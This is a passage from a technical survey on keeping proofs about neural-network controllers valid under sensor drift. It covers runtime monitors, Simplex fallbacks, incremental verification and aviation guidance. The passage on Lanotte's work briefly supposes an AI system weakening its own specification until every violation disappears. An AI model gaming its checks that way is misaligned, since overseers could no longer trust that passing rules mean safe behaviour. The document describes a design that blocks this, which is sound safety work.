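If the car is within r cm of the centre and the sensor error is at most 10 cm, the car will be within r/2 + 5 cm after the next step. A car that starts within 20 cm is therefore within 15 cm after one step, 12.5 cm after two and 11.25 cm after three. The bound keeps shrinking towards 10 cm, so the car is safe for any number of steps.

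Suppose something knocks the sensor's mount out of line by less than 2 degrees. If the car takes its bearings from a point 10 metres ahead, every reading shifts by about 30 cm. The table gives figures in centimetres for a car that starts exactly in the centre. The last column is for a different car, which starts 20 cm to one side with a permitted sensor error of 10 cm.

| Step | Largest offset the proof allows | Offset after the knock | Reading | Offset of a covered car with the same readings |
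|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 15 | −15 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | −22.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 11.25 | −26.25 | 3.75 | −6.25 |

The car leaves the reachable sets at step 2 and enters the unsafe zone at step 3, while its readings approach zero as if it were settling in the centre. The controller works exactly as the proof assumed, but it steers towards a false centre line 30 cm to the side. With a real camera or laser scanner, the network would also start to receive readings taken from positions outside the reachable sets, and nobody has verified its behaviour on those readings.

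Both cars produce identical readings, so a monitor that receives only these readings cannot tell the crash from the safe run. The monitor needs another source of information, such as a second sensor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, therefore asks designers to work out what a monitor can observe and under what conditions it can soundly detect a violation.

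### Verified networks on a real racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified networks on a real F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its LiDAR scanner sends out laser rays and measures how far each one travels before hitting something. The car drove at up to about 2.4 metres per second through corridors with right-angled turns. Ten times a second, a network used the measured distances to set a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side.

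The team wrote equations for the car's motion and a formula for each ray, which divides the distance to the wall by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall. The formula has no error term, so the proofs assume a perfect scanner. The team trained networks in simulation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The training rewarded every step without a crash and penalised sharp steering. The team wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the first turn.

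The verifier proved this for 7 of the 12 networks that used 21 rays, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of the 100 pieces the team had divided the starting range into. It failed with 61 rays, while a full scan has 1,081.

The network took only about a tenth of the verification time. The scanner's geometry was harder. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both cases. The length of a ray almost parallel to a wall is also very sensitive to the car's heading. If the wall is half a metre away, a ray at 10 degrees to its surface travels 2.9 metres, and a ray at 8 degrees travels 3.6 metres.

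The team then drove each of the 12 networks ten times in a corridor of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with the corridor unmodified. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is less strict than the property in the proof. Adding up their results by group gives:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
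|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

About 91% of runs were safe when the reflective surfaces were covered. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in these conditions, but the unverified networks did just as well, so the result is better evidence that the scanner model is accurate when nothing reflects. Verified networks still crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered, because the scanner lost some rays.

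In the unmodified corridor, the share of safe runs fell to 63%, and one verified network went from nine safe runs out of ten to none. The training algorithm predicted the outcome far better than the existence of a proof did. The difficulty of the proof may also have predicted it. The two verified DDPG networks, which had 2 safe runs out of 20 between them, needed a finer division of the starting range than the verified TD3 networks, which had 45 out of 50. The team interprets the need for a finer division as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs, but there are too few networks to separate this effect from that of the algorithm.

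The crashes came from rays that bounced off shiny surfaces and never returned. The scanner reports such a ray as if there were no obstacle in that direction, so a wall can look like an opening. When the team deleted five rays near the turn in simulation, the network that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe only 24% of the time, while one of the TD3 networks was safe 83% of the time. The team could reproduce the fault, but neither algorithm produced a network robust to it. Even with a more realistic sensor model, the team could not have proved the property for many of the networks, because it was false for them.

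### A proof that includes lost rays

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used the recordings from these runs to learn a model of the faults. A generative model suits gradual changes such as blur, but a lost ray makes the reading jump, so they trained a classifier to predict which rays will be lost from the car's position and an ideal scan, and set those rays to the maximum range. They trained a second network, the denoiser, to turn faulty scans back into ideal ones before they reach the controller.

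With both networks in the loop, the verifier proved that one of the TD3 controllers takes the turn safely when it starts anywhere in a 20 cm range. The proof had 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average. That is nearly three years of computing in total, although the pieces can run in parallel.

This repairs much of the original proof, but there is limited evidence that the fault model is accurate. The team had only 115 recorded runs and used all of them for training, leaving no test set. The fault model used in the proof got every ray right in 87% of the scans from these runs. For a controller that crashed in all ten real runs, simulation with this model predicted that 29% of runs would be safe, so the model seems to understate the danger. The team also chose a controller that was already safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified corridor, and did not drive the real car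 with the denoiser. A new metal door would again produce faults that the proof does not cover.

### Monitoring each condition of a proof

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, leave the proof as it is and estimate during operation whether its conditions hold. Their method has three steps:

1. Verify the system and write the conditions of the proof as a logical formula. For example, A₁ might be "the car started in the proved range" and A₂ "the car and its sensors behave as the model predicts". If safety needs both, the formula is "A₁ and A₂". If either of two redundant sensors is enough, it is "A₁ or A₂".
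2. Build a monitor for each condition that reports a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it.
3. Combine the confidences according to the formula. For "A₁ and A₂", the simplest choice is the product M₁ × M₂.

A monitor is calibrated if, whenever it reports a confidence of 0.8, the condition holds 80% of the time. Raw monitors rarely achieve this, so Ruchkin and colleagues adjust them with Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence m with

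m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

and chooses c and d to fit labelled data. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, an overconfident 0.99 becomes 0.91.

They measure the remaining error in three ways. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's reported confidence and the true frequency, and the maximum calibration error is the largest such gap. The conservative calibration error, which matters most for safety, is the largest amount by which the reported confidence exceeds the true frequency.

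Two theorems connect the combined confidence to the real chance of safety. Both require the verifier to have proved that the system is safe whenever the formula holds. The first states that the expected calibration error with respect to safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where

- e₁ limits the share of safe runs among real runs that the model cannot produce,
- e₂ limits the share of safe runs among the model's runs that violate the formula, and
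- e₃ is the combined monitor's expected calibration error with respect to the formula.

The first two premises require most violations to be dangerous. If the conditions are much stricter than necessary, many runs violate them harmlessly, and the operator can infer little about the risk from a low confidence.

The second theorem does not need these premises. It guarantees that if the combined monitor overstates the chance that the formula holds by at most e, it also overstates the chance of safety by at most e. This is because the system is safe whenever the formula holds, so safety is at least as likely as the formula holding. If the formula is sometimes violated without harm, the monitor's output is only a more conservative estimate of safety.

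Neither theorem provides a way to make the combined monitor's error small. Ruchkin and colleagues derive bounds for the product of two monitors, assuming that the conditions are independent given the combined confidence, but these bounds are loose. With the individual errors measured in their first case study, the bound on the product's expected error is above 0.5, while the measured value was 0.087.

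### Two simulated case studies

The first case study uses the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. One of the two monitors estimated whether the starting position and sensor errors were in the range covered by the proof. The other checked whether the last six readings fitted the model, which assumed the gentler of two possible slopes. The team collected 2,002 runs.

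The second is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay 10 to 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the 194 runs, a fin could get stuck and limit how sharply the vehicle turned. The table gives each monitor's AUC for telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

| Confidence used | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone (position) | 0.699 | 0.796 |
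| Second monitor alone (fit to the model) | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.760 | 0.917 |

The product clearly outperforms both monitors on the mountain car. On the underwater vehicle its gain is small, and each figure varied by about 0.01 across repeated random splits of the data. The Bayesian method did much better on the underwater vehicle. It learns from data in which both monitors run together, so it may capture a dependence between them that the product doesn't account for. It also accumulates evidence over time, which could explain its advantage just as well.

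The measured errors were well below the first theorem's limit. On the mountain car, 18% of runs that violated the conditions were still safe. Adding the product's error of 0.087 gives a limit of about 0.27, and the measured error with respect to safety was 0.129. For the underwater vehicle, the limit is about 0.17 and the measured error was 0.107. The worst overstatement of confidence is more worrying, at about 18 percentage points in both studies. A reported confidence of 90% could therefore mean a 72% chance of safety, which is too imprecise for a system that must almost never fail. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning and not as the final check on safety.

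### When conditions fail together

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that violations are independent, but fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. For two conditions that each hold 90% of the time, the table compares independent violations with violations that always come from one shared cause.

| | Independent | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 81% | 90% |
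| At least one holds | 99% | 90% |

If the proof needs both conditions, multiplying their probabilities gives 81% when the true figure is 90%, which causes unnecessary alarms. If one working sensor is enough, the same assumption of independence gives 99% when the true figure is 90%, so the system fails ten times as often as predicted.

In general, let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each condition holds, and let c be their covariance, which is positive when they tend to fail together. Then

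P(both hold) = p₁p₂ + c

P(at least one holds) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − c

Leaving out a positive c makes the first result too low and the second too high. The same holds at any given value of the combined confidence.

Ruchkin and colleagues say that independence was approximately true in their case studies and that assuming it is conservative unless the conditions share a cause of violation. Their warning about shared causes is right for redundant sensors but wrong for conditions that must all hold, as in both case studies, because a shared cause then makes the product of the conditions' probabilities more conservative. The product is too optimistic when violations coincide less often than they would by chance. If each of two conditions fails 10% of the time but they never fail together, both hold only 80% of the time, while the product gives 81%.

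Drift can also invalidate the monitor's calibration. Suppose a monitor gives the all-clear 95% of the time when its condition holds and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the condition fails 5% of the time in the calibration data, it holds in 99% of all-clears. If it fails half the time in winter, it holds in only 83% of that season's all-clears. The monitor's error rates haven't changed, and it still reports 99%. Recalibrating it takes new data labeled with whether the condition held, and the operator often cannot observe that.

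### A condition on the network's output

For some systems, engineers can derive a condition that a program can check without estimating anything. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

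Their method never analyses the network or the camera:

1. Describe the controller and the aircraft's motion with a finite number of positions and headings.
2. Allow the network's estimate to be anything at each step, however wrong.
3. Work backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that would lead there.
4. Forbid those estimates and no others.

The result is the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition that still guarantees safety. The true position is usually unknown in operation, so the team also computed a version that refers only to the network's estimates. In the coarsest model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, and makes one right turn is then in the right-hand band, heading right. Going straight or turning right again would be unsafe, so the monitor accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left.

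This monitor is small, with 7 states for a model that has 99 and 301 states for the finest model, which has 92,709. A laptop computed the larger monitor in 82 seconds. The monitor guarantees safety in the model even if fog makes every estimate wrong, because the proof requires no assumptions about the network.

But the guarantee depends heavily on the model of motion. In that model, the starting point and the commands completely determine where the aircraft is, so the monitor can track it without camera input. This would explain why the monitor has as many states as there are combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. On a real taxiway, wind and worn tyres add a small error to each movement, and after enough steps the monitor would be tracking the wrong position. Changes in the tyres could therefore break the guarantee, even though camera drift cannot. The version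 that also refers to the true position avoids this problem but requires a second, trustworthy sensor.

Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated from 11,108 pictures how often the network would violate the condition. For both versions they tried, the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. If each step had a 1% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one would be 63% after 100 steps. The alarm comes before the dangerous command, as the barrier monitor of Henzinger and colleagues warns before the system leaves the certified region, but something else must then take over.

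The method also requires an output with a physical meaning, such as metres from a line. Many newer systems pass learned embeddings from one network to the next without computing a position. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing the specifications over these embeddings. The reliability of such specifications depends on how well the embeddings represent the world, and drift can change that.

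### Sensor bounds taken from data

A worst-case bound on a LiDAR scanner's error is useless if any ray can go missing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the bound from recorded runs and uses it to compute reachable sets. The resulting guarantee holds with a chosen confidence instead of certainty.

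Conformal prediction works well for bounding a single error, but a 7-second run at ten readings a second has 70 of them. To be 95% sure about the whole run by treating each step separately, engineers would need 99.93% confidence at each step, and a finite bound would then require at least 1,399 recorded runs. Geng, Waite and their colleagues divide the states into regions and bound the error separately in each, because errors depend on where the car is. If a scanner loses rays only when it faces a shiny wall, for example, the bound can stay tight everywhere else. On the mountain car and a LiDAR racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. The guarantee still applies only to new runs whose starting states and errors resemble those in the recorded runs.

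*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) handles drift that engineers can foresee by building a separate probabilistic model of the network's errors for each environmental condition. Each model needs its own recordings from every state, so an unforeseen condition has no model.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give a guarantee that can weaken as the surroundings change. They point out that earlier proofs based on bounded or probabilistic perception errors give no guarantee once the distribution of images differs from the one the model is based on. They prove that a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β for all error probabilities within a given range. When the system moves to a new environment, they use data from there to compute the probability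 1 − γ that the new error probabilities are still in that range.

With β = 5% and γ = 10%, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. If γ rises to 60%, the guaranteed probability drops to 38%, although the system may be much safer than that. In tests that included the mountain car, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. However, updating the guarantee requires new data that record the true state alongside the network's estimate, so somebody must first run the system in the new environment with a trusted way of measuring its position.

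## Fallback, recovery and renewed proof after an alarm

An alarm keeps a system safe only if something else takes over from the network early enough to succeed. Engineers then have to decide when to return control to the network, which may first need new data, retraining and a new proof.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for handing over control, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller, possibly an unproved neural network, with a less capable but provably safe fallback. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a decision module monitors the system's state and the network's commands, and switches to the fallback when it detects an unsafe action. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with dual controls. An instructor who takes over too late cannot prevent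 a crash, and the paper calls the switching logic the key design challenge.

A sound rule switches while the fallback can still succeed. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, started there, provably keeps the system safe from then on. At each step, the decision module does the following:

1. It computes every state the system could reach before the next decision, whatever the network commands.
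2. If all these states are recoverable, it leaves the network in control.
3. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback immediately.

A system that starts in a recoverable state is then still in one at every later decision, so the fallback always takes over in time. This argument requires no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee holds even if drift ruins the network's answers. That makes Simplex attractive when nobody can predict the drift.

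*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought in which engineers can use controllers they could not otherwise certify, provided they rigorously verify the fallback, the monitor and the decision logic. Drift can affect those parts too. In the corridor example, a decision module using the knocked sensor would have calculated that the car was almost on the centre line as it entered the unsafe zone.

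Allowing for every possible command also makes the set of reachable states large, so the fallback may take over long before it has to. A program can keep the set smaller by computing it during operation, starting from the current state. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes a method that does this with boxes and limits on computing time. In one demonstration, an underwater vehicle lost a thruster, and the program projected where the vehicle could go under normal and degraded control.

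Proving a fallback safe in advance can be as hard as proving the network safe, especially if the fallback is a sophisticated controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with run-time checks. For example, a program can store a complete plan for stopping a car. It accepts a new command from the network only if it can find a plan that would still stop the car afterwards. Otherwise, it carries out the stored plan. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions within each group, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

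### How early the alarm has to come

A car travelling at speed v covers a distance v·t while the system spends t seconds detecting a problem and switching. If the fallback then brakes at a rate b, the car needs a further v²/(2b) to stop:

distance needed = v·t + v²/(2b)

A vehicle moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that takes 0.6 seconds to detect a problem and switch to the fallback, then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 12 + 33.3 = 45.3 metres to stop. The problem therefore has to become detectable at least that far from the obstacle. If detection relies on a statistical test that needs 4 seconds of data, and switching takes another 0.1 seconds, the distance rises to about 115 metres.

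| Time to detect and switch | Braking rate | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 6 m/s² | 12 m | 33.3 m | 45.3 m |
| 4.1 s | 6 m/s² | 82 m | 33.3 m | 115.3 m |
| 0.6 s | 3 m/s² | 12 m | 66.7 m | 78.7 m |

The last row could describe a wet road. If engineers had proved the fallback for a dry road and set the alarm for 45.3 metres, the car would hit the obstacle there at about 14 m/s. The rain that blurred the camera's pictures would also have broken the proof's assumption that the road is dry.

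A slow test limits how fast the car can safely drive. If the system can see only 60 metres ahead, the car can drive at up to 23 m/s with the 0.6-second delay, but only 12 m/s with the 4.1-second delay. Slow tests are better suited to slow drift. If a lens clouds over for weeks before it causes errors, a day-long test still gives the operator time to take the car off the road.

### Systems that cannot stop

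An aircraft in flight can't brake to a halt, and an artificial pancreas can't just stop, because the patient still needs insulin. In such systems the fallback has to keep doing the job, perhaps less well, for as long as necessary.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft, sets an outer limit that the system must never cross and an inner threshold at which the fallback takes over. After a takeover, the system may return inside the threshold and give control back to the network. It may also stay between the threshold and the outer limit under the fallback's control, which still counts as safe. If it crosses the outer limit, the safety system has failed.

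The longer a fallback stays in control, the more likely it is to fail. If it has a 1% chance of failing each hour and the nearest airport is three hours away, the total risk is about 3%. The hybrid ACAS Xu design largely avoids this problem because its stored table can give advice indefinitely.

Returning control to the network quickly can make the system switch back and forth many times near the threshold, which ASTM tells designers to prevent. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, instead return control to the network and retrain it during operation after it gives a potentially unsafe command. They tested this on a ground rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas. Retraining would void a proof about the network, but the Simplex guarantee still holds because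 it doesn't depend on such a proof.

### A bound on the total risk

A short calculation combines the reliability of the monitor with that of the fallback. Take a system that makes many trips, and let

- v be the share of trips on which a condition of the proof fails,
- m be the share of those trips with no alarm in time,
- f be the share of normal trips with a false alarm, and
- q be the share of alarms after which the fallback fails.

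Suppose the proof rules out harm whenever its conditions hold. Harm then requires either a violation with no timely alarm, or an alarm followed by a failure of the fallback. The probability that one of two things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(harm) ≤ v·m + a·q, where a = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

is the share of trips with an alarm. With v = 5%, m = 10%, f = 2% and q = 1%, there is an alarm on 6.4% of trips and the bound is 0.5% + 0.064%, or about 0.56%. Each later row of the table changes one of these numbers.

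| Situation | From missed violations | From failed fallbacks | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.50% | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| Misses rise to 50% | 2.50% | 0.04% | 2.5% |
| Violations rise to 50% | 5.00% | 0.46% | 5.5% |
| Fallback fails after 20% of alarms | 0.50% | 1.28% | 1.8% |
| Exact check with no misses | 0 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

Without a monitor, the bound would be 5%. The monitor and fallback originally reduce it by a factor of nine, but if a new kind of drift raises the miss rate to 50%, they reduce it only by a factor of two. An operator may not notice this, because the share of trips with an alarm falls from 6.4% to 4.4%, which looks like an improvement.

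The true risk may be much lower than the bound, since many violations do no harm. But the bound leaves out errors in the specification and in the model of the vehicle. An alarm that comes too late counts as a miss, so a detector's published miss rate is too low if it was measured without regard to the deadline.

### Transforming drifted inputs

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, object to systems that abstain from deciding whenever they detect drift, even if it is harmless. In hospitals, needless alarms cause alarm fatigue, which endangers patients. Doing nothing can also be dangerous if no human is there to help. Lin and Lee propose monitoring safety directly and transforming drifted inputs so that the network can still use them.

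In their example of direct monitoring, the monitor predicts a vehicle's path and calculates how close it will come to breaking a safety rule. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from obstacles and the predicted path passes 3 metres from one, the margin is 1 metre. The monitor puts an uncertainty interval around this margin and raises an alarm if any of the interval is below zero, which would mean a violation. With an uncertainty of 1.5 metres, the margin could be as low as −0.5 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm.

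Adaptive conformal inference sets the width of the interval, so its coverage guarantee holds under any drift, but only as a long-run average. In simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, the monitor caught most violations in good time even after the data had drifted. Letting the path predictor keep learning reduced false alarms. The program is still too slow for a vehicle to use in real time.

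The other example, SuperStAR, changes the incoming pictures and leaves the classifier as it is. A program trained by reinforcement learning applies a series of standard image operations, such as removing noise or evening out the brightness. It chooses operations that reduce the Wasserstein distance between the incoming pictures and a set of familiar ones. The method recovered part of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost to weather and other corruption.

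Lin and Lee do not claim to prove anything about the transformed pictures. An existing theorem could cover a transformed picture that lies in the proved region, and a program can sometimes check exactly whether it does. But the theorem would help only if the transformed picture had the same correct answer as the original.

In the two-unit network, a transform could add 0.6 to the second value of the drifted pair (0.5, −0.1). This gives (0.5, 0.5), the centre of the proved square, where the output is provably positive. The correction is right if the second sensor was reading 0.6 too low. If the sensor was working and the value really had fallen, the theorem applies to a pair that doesn't describe the real situation, and a check on the transformed pair raises no alarm.

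A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee correct answers. Replacing every incoming picture with a random familiar one would make the distance nearly zero, but the answers would be useless. SuperStAR makes such failures much less likely by using only operations that are supposed to preserve a picture's meaning, but someone must justify that assumption for each operation.

Engineers can sometimes correct a drift that they understand exactly. If a camera adds 0.05 to every pixel value, subtracting 0.05 restores the original picture, and any certificate for the original applies again. Subtraction doesn't recover values that the camera cut off at 1, however. Fog can't be reversed exactly either, because some of the detail is lost.

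### Proving a retrained network

Retraining the network on data from the new conditions is often a better remedy, but the old proof applies only to the old weights, so it does not cover the retrained network even if the weights change only slightly.

Sometimes engineers can transfer the old proof by bounding the difference between the two networks. Suppose retraining changes the two-unit network to

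y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.05 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

On the square within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5), the second unit outputs at most 0.2, so the output changes by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The old proof showed that y was at least 0.6, so y is now at least 0.59. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) points to methods that analyse the difference between closely related networks, and suggests they could let engineers reuse results after a modification.

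When the old proof needed many splits, the verifier can also reuse those. With a half-width of 0.4, the original proof had to split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. A verifier starting from scratch on the new network first computes a useless lower bound of −0.22 on the whole square, then bounds of 0.16 and 0.2 on the two halves. A verifier that reuses the old split starts with the halves and computes two bounds instead of three.

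Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN on this idea:

1. IVAN stores the splits from the original proof as a tree.
2. It moves the splits that helped most towards the top and removes those that helped little.
3. It starts the new proof from the ends of this smaller tree and computes every bound again with the new weights.
4. Wherever a bound is too weak, it splits further.

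In a four-unit example, a proof from scratch required nine bounds and IVAN required three. IVAN reuses only the choice of cases from the old proof, so the new proof is as sound as one from scratch.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a proof from scratch for MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. The largest speed-up was 43 times. The average speed-ups do little to extend what verifiers can handle, because each further level of splitting can double the work, so a factor of 3.8 allows about two more levels in the same time.

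IVAN works best when the weights change little, such as when engineers round them to save memory or fine-tune the network lightly. Adapting the network to a new climate may change them much more. The updated network also needs the same arrangement of units as the original, because the stored tree refers to those units.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds up a series of proofs about one unchanged network. When the Marabou verifier finds that no input can produce a certain combination of unit modes, it records the conflict and skips that combination in later proofs. In the two-unit network, the sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.2 everywhere on the square of half-width 0.4, so the first unit cannot be off there. This also holds on any square inside it, but not on a square of half-width 0.6, where the sum can reach −0.2.

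Reusing recorded conflicts made the tested proofs up to 1.9 times as fast. The conflicts are guaranteed to remain valid only if the weights stay the same and the new specification is narrower, so they offer little help when drift calls for new weights or a region elsewhere.

### Changing weights to satisfy a specification

Retraining and then verifying can take several attempts because training does not guarantee that the network satisfies the specification. Provable repair instead treats the specification as a constraint on the weights and searches for a change that satisfies it.

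Suppose engineers find that inputs near (0.5, −0.1) have become common and that y should be positive for them. They decide to change only the weight w on the second unit:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − w · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

On the square of half-width 0.05 around that point, both units are always on, so y is linear and its minimum lies at a corner. At the corner (0.45, −0.15), y is 0.3 − 0.6w, which is positive only if w is below 0.5. The other three corners allow larger values of w. Setting w = 0.4 therefore keeps y at or above 0.06 on the whole new square, which proves the property there. On the original square, interval arithmetic now gives y ≥ 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72, a higher bound than before.

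The repair also changes outputs it was not meant to change. At (0.9, −0.2), the original network gave −0.4 and the repaired one gives 0.26. Neither proof covers that point, so if the output there should be negative, the repair has introduced an error that the proofs do not rule out. Engineers can limit such errors by adding more constraints and keeping the change small, but they still have to test the repaired network on ordinary data.

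Larger networks have many more weights and combinations of modes. If engineers change an early layer, they also change which inputs switch the later units on, so the constraints are no longer linear inequalities.

### Revising the specification itself

Drift can also make the specification outdated. For example, a hospital might require staff to respond to a low-oxygen alert within five minutes in 90% of cases. After a change in staffing or patients, the ward may constantly fall short of this requirement. Monitoring these failures isn't enough to determine whether the requirement no longer suits the ward or care has become worse.

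Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, studies AI systems that propose new versions of such rules. A system that could freely rewrite its own specification could eliminate every violation by weakening the rules, so in Lanotte's design a separate program decides whether to accept each proposal. Designers fix a protected core that no revision may remove, and limit the response times and success rates a rule may use.

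Even if a revised rule keeps the core in its text, a high overall success rate can hide failures on the protected cases. Suppose the rule covers 1,000 alerts, 50 of them protected. If staff respond in time to 931 of the 950 unprotected alerts but only 20 of the 50 protected ones, the overall success rate is 95.1%, while the rate for protected alerts is 40%. Lanotte's program therefore collects new cases after the revision is proposed and requires enough evidence of success both overall and on the protected cases.

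This can be very slow when protected cases are rare. The hospital needs 738 cases to show a success rate to within 5 percentage points at 97.5% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, the standard statistical bound on which Lanotte builds. If one alert in 20 is protected, the hospital has to wait for nearly 15,000 alerts.

The design also limits the chance of ever accepting an unsupported revision by giving each decision a smaller share of a fixed error allowance than the one before. A 5% allowance could give 2.5% to the first decision, 1.25% to the next, and so on. Each alert keeps the rule that was active when it occurred, so a later revision can't turn an old failure into a success.

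These guarantees cover only the cases used as evidence. Lanotte acknowledges that applying them to future cases requires an extra assumption of stability, which further drift would break. The experiments used synthetic data, and the rules concern the timing of events, not a network's inputs and outputs. But the danger of weakening a rule until it passes also applies to network proofs, since a verifier can easily prove a property that places no constraint on the network.

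### Aviation guidance in 2026

Of the guidance for aviation, ASTM's standard deals most directly with fallbacks, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The safety system's coverage is the set of conditions in which at least one fallback and at least one monitor provably work:

coverage = (conditions covered by a fallback) ∩ (conditions covered by a monitor)

If the fallback works only on dry runways and the monitor only in daylight, the safety system covers only dry runways in daylight. Designers must ensure that the aircraft uses the system only in those conditions. Drift can make it hard to check whether those conditions still hold, because the check requires reliable measurements.

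ASTM therefore requires the fallback to use only checked data. For example, a compass sensor's readings must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. A sensor misaligned by 30 degrees would pass that test, so the standard also requires a comparison with other measurements and known physics. Designers must account for the full time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends that they define an acceptable false-alarm rate but doesn't specify a value.

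One attraction for manufacturers is that they can upgrade the network after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback. However, an upgrade that changes how the aircraft flies might still take it outside the conditions that the monitor and fallback cover.

Guidance on the network itself is less settled. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a draft standard for developing aircraft and air-traffic systems that use machine learning. It covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, so it would exclude a network that retrains itself in flight. In aircraft, it applies only up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of development assurance. The two organisations aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed a target date of 31 December 2026.

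The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft technical guidance that it says extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

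In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes performance monitoring in its assurance framework and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they detect and manage data drift. The paper sets no limit on how often applicants may miss drift or how long they may take to detect it.

EASA's approach also requires developers to define an operational design domain, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes as the operating conditions for the machine-learning part of a system. An aircraft can check many of these conditions directly, such as its altitude or the time of day. But a camera lens can cloud over while altitude and time of day stay within their limits, so monitoring the domain catches that drift only if the domain includes the state of the lens.

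## Proofs and monitoring as a safety case for general AI systems

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an aircraft, the argument can rest on a list of operating conditions and a fallback that engineers understand well. Some researchers want equally strong arguments for general AI systems, which write software, plan experiments and answer questions on almost any subject. Nobody can list the operating conditions of such a system in advance, and much of the harm it could do would happen long after it answered. Researchers therefore disagree about how much proofs can contribute to its safety case, even when a monitor checks whether the conditions the proofs assume still hold.

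### A world model, a specification and a verifier

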